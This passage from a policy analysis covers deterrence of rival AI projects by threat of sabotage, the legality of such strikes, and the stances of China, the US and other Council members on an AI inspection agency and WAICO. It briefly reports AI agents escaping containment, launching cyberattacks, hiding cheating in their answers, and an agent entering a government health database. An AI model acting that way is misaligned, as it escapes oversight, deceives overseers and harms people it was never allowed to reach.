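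Mazarr wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to keep up with each other's progress and to make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment when one country could take over. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over a race, drawing on the measures that steadied nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. This advice conflicts with MAIM, because a country that disperses and protects its data centres takes away its rival's means of sabotage. It also leaves nobody able to stop a reckless project.

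### Whether sabotage would be lawful

Hendrycks and Khoja call the threat of sabotage self-defence and say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. This is a political argument, and they cite no treaty or court ruling for it. The law is much less favourable to their argument, at least for physical attacks.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as force itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data centres could therefore break the Charter with the threat alone, unless the bombing would be lawful self-defence.

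Training a model is not the armed attack that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires for self-defence. Lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack usually cite the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote about the case that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Before a superintelligence project became an attack, its owner would have to finish the system, turn it into weapons and decide to use them.

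A government could reply that the training run was its last chance to act. Israel made a similar case after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike in resolution 487. The precedent weakens the legal case for MAIM but matters less in practice, since a permanent member that bombed a data centre could veto any resolution condemning it.

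Loss of control fits Article 51 even less well, because an accident is not an attack by anyone. The nearest legal argument is "necessity", which can excuse an unlawful act if nothing else would avert a grave and imminent danger. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the UN's International Law Commission, necessity does not excuse aggression, so it might cover a cyber operation but hardly a missile strike.

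Cyber operations are harder to classify. Many governments would treat one that destroyed equipment as a use of force, much as they would a bombing. One that only spoiled a training run would probably not be a use of force, though it might still be unlawful interference in another country's affairs.

A government might defend the milder kind of operation as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Under the Commission's articles, countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible. They must also respond to an earlier violation. MAIM in its simplest form fails this requirement because no general treaty forbids a government to train a frontier model.

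Under a treaty with a compute threshold, a run above the threshold would be unlawful, and an injured party could respond with trade restrictions or perhaps limited cyber interference. It would do so at its own risk, because a state that takes countermeasures over a violation that never happened itself acts unlawfully. Evidence from inspectors would reduce that risk considerably. The treaty still could not make bombing lawful, and neither could the right to protective actions in MIRI's draft agreement.

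### What an agency could add

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed a line, but under MAIM it would get them by threatening to respond to a violation it cannot yet detect. An agency that both countries had already joined would avoid this problem, but it would require the cooperation that MAIM was meant to do without.

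Hendrycks and Khoja also think that governments afraid of sabotage will want to show that their projects are harmless, and that this transparency, backed by a threat, will eventually make agreements enforceable. Their view is compatible with *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which says that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it, and that governments can deliberately increase both visibility and the ability to disrupt. Delaney writes that a lasting balance "depends crucially on verification", because a government that cannot check on its rival will feel pressure to cheat first.

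Suppose American intelligence reports that China has filled a new data centre with 100,000 advanced chips. Without inspectors, the president has to guess what the chips are for. Inspectors might find that they run a consumer chatbot, and he could then leave the data centre alone. If the chips are training a prohibited model, the agency can give the evidence to every member at once. China's partners would then know what it had done, and China would find it harder to call an American response unprovoked.

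To support deterrence by threat of sabotage, the agency would need speed more than authority. Its inspectors would have to send their measurements directly to governments, as the technical body would under MIRI's draft agreement, because a board might take months to reach a finding. The agency would also suit the earlier red lines that Abecassis prefers, since its inspectors could count chips. Governments would keep spying because a secret project could escape the inspectors entirely.

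A list of sites for inspectors could also serve as a list of targets, as with the Soviet plants in 1946. The largest sites are hard to hide, but a government might refuse to give an agency details of their power supply or security if a rival could use the agency's reports for sabotage. An attack could end the inspections, as the strikes on Iran largely did.

The two approaches therefore support each other best when nobody carries out the threat. Mazarr would reject the threat altogether, but he too wants the fullest possible knowledge of Chinese AI programmes, and inspectors could supply some of it. An agency's measurements would help a government whether it was preparing to sabotage a rival or looking for a reason not to.

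## What China, the United States and the other permanent members would accept

Inspectors can enter an American or Chinese data centre only with the host government's permission, and any permanent member can veto a Security Council decision to punish a violation. Most of the proposals therefore depend on what the permanent members would agree to.

Support for global AI governance can mean negotiating through the UN, creating a new body, or letting that body's findings lead to penalties. China's public position seems to favor the first two but not the third, and the United States rejects nearly all of it.

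| Permanent member | UN as the forum | A new international body | Coercive enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, as the "main channel" | Yes, and it has founded one | No stated support, and opposition to unilateral sanctions |
| United States | For discussion only | No | Not by an international body |
| Russia | Yes | Yes, as a member of China's organisation | No stated support |
| United Kingdom | Yes, alongside the G20 | Common principles and standards | No stated support |
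| France | Yes, including the Security Council | An international framework | A suggested condition on market access |

### What China has put in writing

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China also stresses sovereignty, saying that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and that suppliers of AI products must respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

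Chinese diplomats generally use that last phrase for sanctions that a government imposes without the Security Council's authority. China doesn't object to all sanctions, and it voted for the Council's sanctions on Iran in 2006. A treaty that referred violations to the Council would be compatible with the Initiative. Supply denial, or a group of certified countries that refused to trade with everyone else, would be much harder to reconcile with it. China's wording therefore allows for enforcement through the Council, where China has a veto, but counts against most ways of avoiding that veto.

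*China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), released on 26 July, describes AI as an international public good. It lists respect for sovereignty among its principles and supports the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI governance. On safety, China wants risk assessments, shared information about threats and better emergency response. The plan sets out no way to inspect whether governments comply and no penalty for those that don't.

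### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference where China released the plan. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, also in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

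WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to Xinhua. China ratified the agreement first, by a decision of its legislature's Standing Committee on 6 November that Beijing Daily published. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, Klerk.ru reports.

China and Russia are the only permanent members of the Security Council that have joined. Most of the other countries that joined are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Iran. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed the call by Stubb and Støre two months later, so at least some governments see no conflict between joining and signing.

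WAICO's work, as officials have described it so far, has little to do with catching violations. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, summarises the agreement, under which a governing council takes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. WAICO's priorities are training people, sharing technology, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's role. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds common technical standards and support for open-source AI. Neither summary mentions inspectors, findings of noncompliance or reports to the Security Council, and neither gives the governing council's voting rule.

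WAICO looks much more like the IAEA's programs for helping members use nuclear technology than like its safeguards system. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

People disagree about how WAICO fits with China's support for the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. 24 Chasa reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, backed both WAICO and the UN's own process at a briefing in New York on 31 July.

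Independence from the UN would not stop WAICO from referring violations to the Security Council, since the IAEA is also independent and its Board does this. WAICO's members could take on a similar duty, but they would first need rules that bind governments.

### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but this was its first meeting about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the four invited speakers as Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

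The July attack on Hugging Face was the main example. Bengio said that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He called for governments to license frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry, saying that the race results from their own choices.

Amodei gave the most detailed list of requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted:

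- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons
- common standards for testing models
- stronger systems for evaluation and verification
- international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents

Altman's request was more general. He said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them.

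Amodei's agreements would need someone to decide what happens when a government breaks them. In the published accounts, neither he nor the other invited speakers asked the Council to make that decision. The meeting was a briefing, which does not require a vote, and it seems to have produced no resolution or presidential statement.

France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry more accessible, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If other members accepted this, the Council could one day treat a particular AI project as a threat to the peace and use Chapter VII without waiting for a treaty, though any permanent member could still veto the decision.

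China's Fu Cong came closer than the United States to asking for international rules. According to CNews, citing Politico, he wanted governments to form a consensus-based global governance system as soon as possible, with institutional mechanisms to protect international peace and security. He also called for technical standards, better laws and emergency response measures.

"Consensus-based" rule-making would let any participant, not only the five permanent members, block a rule before there was anything to enforce. China would have a veto over both the rules and their enforcement by the Security Council, and so would the United States if it took part in the rule-making.

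Fu also said that each country has the right to choose its AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and market principles, 24 Chasa reports. He was probably responding to American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology. But a government could use the same principle against an import ban on AI from uncertified countries, because the ban would limit what its companies could buy.

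He was stricter about companies, saying that "tech giants" should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A Chinese regulator could provide that oversight without foreign inspectors. On military AI, etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports that he asked governments to act cautiously, avoid an arms race and leave final decisions to humans. Governments would apparently monitor their own compliance with these duties.

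Two months later, in a Council debate on settling disputes, Fu again called the UN the main channel for governing technology. Elbalad reports that he also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up technological barriers. Xi had made the point about national security in Shanghai in July, where he also asked that AI stay under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The objection clearly applies to American chip controls, which the US government justifies on national security grounds. China could also use it to resist Chapter VII measures, which likewise depend on treating AI as a security matter.

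### What the United States rejects

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would reject centralised international control of AI. He has taken nearly the same position on several occasions. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

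President Trump took the same position before the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any attempt to create a global system to control AI, CNews reports, and said the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay ahead. Kratsios cited the speech in the Council the next day and said the United States would accept no "globalist scheme of control", dpa-AFX reports. He said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

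The American view of the risks seems to have changed. In 2025, according to the United Nations summary of that meeting, Kratsios listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. By 2026 he said that the government had acted to keep the frontier of superintelligence moving "safely and responsibly". He accepted that the technology was advancing rapidly but denied that this was a reason to pause it or to "constrain it with new global governance structures". Worse incidents may therefore not persuade the United States to support an agency, since it can take a danger seriously and still want to deal with it alone.

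Kratsios wants governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices. His approach would allow most of the testing that Stubb and Støre asked for. It would rule out an agency with power over an American company, and presumably also public findings by an agency with no power to punish.

The United States can veto any punishment by the Council, so fear of punishment can't explain much of this opposition. It has more to lose at the earlier stages, when a UN agency might adopt standards or make findings by majority vote, with no American veto. The General Assembly has already appointed the scientific panel over American objections, and the United States can no longer assume, as it could in 1946, that it would win such votes.

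The United States also has less need of an agency than most countries do. Its export controls already let it pressure other countries without asking the Security Council, and an agency might require it to justify those controls.

The United States and China both appeal to sovereignty. According to CNews, Kratsios said that countries should preserve "national sovereignty" in governing AI and not hand the responsibility to international organisations. China invokes sovereignty mainly against foreign pressure and technological monopoly. Either government could cite sovereignty to turn inspectors away.

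A future American president could return to the more open US position of 2023, although Congress might resist a treaty that let foreign inspectors into American companies.

### Russia, Britain and France

Russia has become more willing to discuss AI in international bodies, as long as they are not Western ones, but this does not commit it to inspections. In 2023 it doubted that AI was a matter for the Council, and it later warned against Western-led rules. It is now a founding member of WAICO and promotes its views through BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the UN's dialogue on AI, according to Klerk.ru.

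Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was "practically impossible" for technical reasons. He cited secret projects, the very large number of users and how easily developers can build AI into other systems. This is his own view, not government policy, but Moscow could use it to argue against an agency.

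Britain wants common rules but has not proposed a body to enforce them. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband said governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government to protect our people". He wanted rigorous tests of frontier models, enough access for governments to see what companies are doing, and stronger defences against misuse. He said Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" and make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027.

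Miliband also said that Britain's AI Security Institute works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading companies. The institute depends on that cooperation for much of its access. Britain would probably hesitate to support an agency that Washington opposed, and it did not sign the September call.

France has gone furthest of the five. It joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. It then called the September meeting and hosted the Paris talks in November. Barrot asked the Council for an international framework to regulate AI. Macron later suggested a penalty involving market access, the only penalty a permanent member has proposed in these discussions. France has campaigned to limit the veto over mass atrocities and might accept a similar limit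 for AI, but it has not publicly proposed one.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The day after the Council meeting, Trump received Xi at the White House. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Trump said the two countries would hold important discussions on AI, and Xi said both had a responsibility to keep it under human control.

On 25 September the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither government seems to have published detailed terms or the result of a later meeting.

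The NYU Center on International Cooperation calls the arrangement "narrow". An incident channel would let one government warn the other that an AI system had escaped or attacked something, and perhaps keep the other from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel would rely on each government to report its own incidents. Nothing published so far gives either side a right to check the other's data centres.

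Still, the United States agreed to this dialogue within days of rejecting global governance, which suggests it will accept talks like these, with no vote, no international staff and no third country that could judge American conduct. China gave up nothing in the UN by joining. If the two governments ever agreed on limits, their talks could become the "trust but verify" bargain that Wasil recommends.

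Other countries would have little protection under such a bargain. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia is not part of the bilateral channel, and the American government would prefer to handle such cases through national institutions and voluntary cooperation. Under the system Fu described, Australia might complain to an international body, but the United States could block a response that required consensus. If Australia went to the Security Council instead, the United States could veto any Chapter VII measures.

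### Why a UN-centred agency suits China

If an agency referred violations to the Security Council, China could veto penalties against itself and against partners such as Iran. It could not veto trade penalties imposed outside the Council, and it has already faced several years of American chip controls. A Chinese government that expected some kind of enforcement would therefore have good reason to prefer enforcement through the Council.

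China also gains support among developing countries. Delegations mentioned artificial intelligence in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Many of those governments have no frontier developer and want training, computing power and a say in the rules. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. More than 70 countries and international organisations sent representatives to China's July briefing, according to 24 Chasa. During the same months, the United States mostly told these governments what it would not join.

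China could want these advantages and still sincerely want safety rules. Its leaders could fear the loss of human control of AI as much as anyone, and a veto would make binding rules safer for them to sign. A treaty written by a few rich countries also wouldn't give them the same legitimacy.

### A route to binding rules, or protection from them

On a hopeful reading, China has accepted the principle of international rules, and governments can negotiate the rest. Guerreschi assumes something similar when he expects Xi to be easier to persuade than Trump. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thinks WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, KBC reports. On that hopeful reading, China would start with training and standards, then accept verification once other governments trusted the organisation. The IAEA's powers also grew over decades.

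SESEC is more sceptical and sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to build "an alternative governance architecture, rather than accepting existing rules". It leaves open whether the organisation will be pluralist or will mainly spread Chinese-led standards. A harsher critic could add that a process based on sovereignty and consensus lets China appear cooperative for years without accepting a limit. China would then need its veto only if it failed to stop a rule from being written.

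China's speeches fit both readings, and so do WAICO's growing membership and its training programmes. Evidence that could separate them would have to involve some cost to China:

- **Inspection.** China could offer to let foreign inspectors count chips or check training runs at one of its own data centres. A government that wanted only protection would insist on checking itself.
- **Voting.** WAICO's governing council could make findings by majority, with the accused member unable to block them. A consensus rule would point the other way.
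- **Military projects.** China could support limits that cover state and military laboratories. If it wanted rules for companies only, it could move a prohibited project into the army.
- **Referral.** China could agree in advance not to veto action on a verified violation, at least when the violator was another country. Its veto in September 2026 of further monitoring of the Iran sanctions is a bad sign, though the legal dispute over those sanctions makes it an imperfect test.

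The second reading seems somewhat better supported so far, because China has published a good deal on sovereignty and almost nothing on how anyone would check its compliance. But the American refusal weakens this evidence. China risks little by calling for global governance while it expects the United States to block it, and it has little reason to offer inspections that the United States would not accept in return. A serious American offer of mutual inspections would test China's position much more quickly than another debate in the Council.
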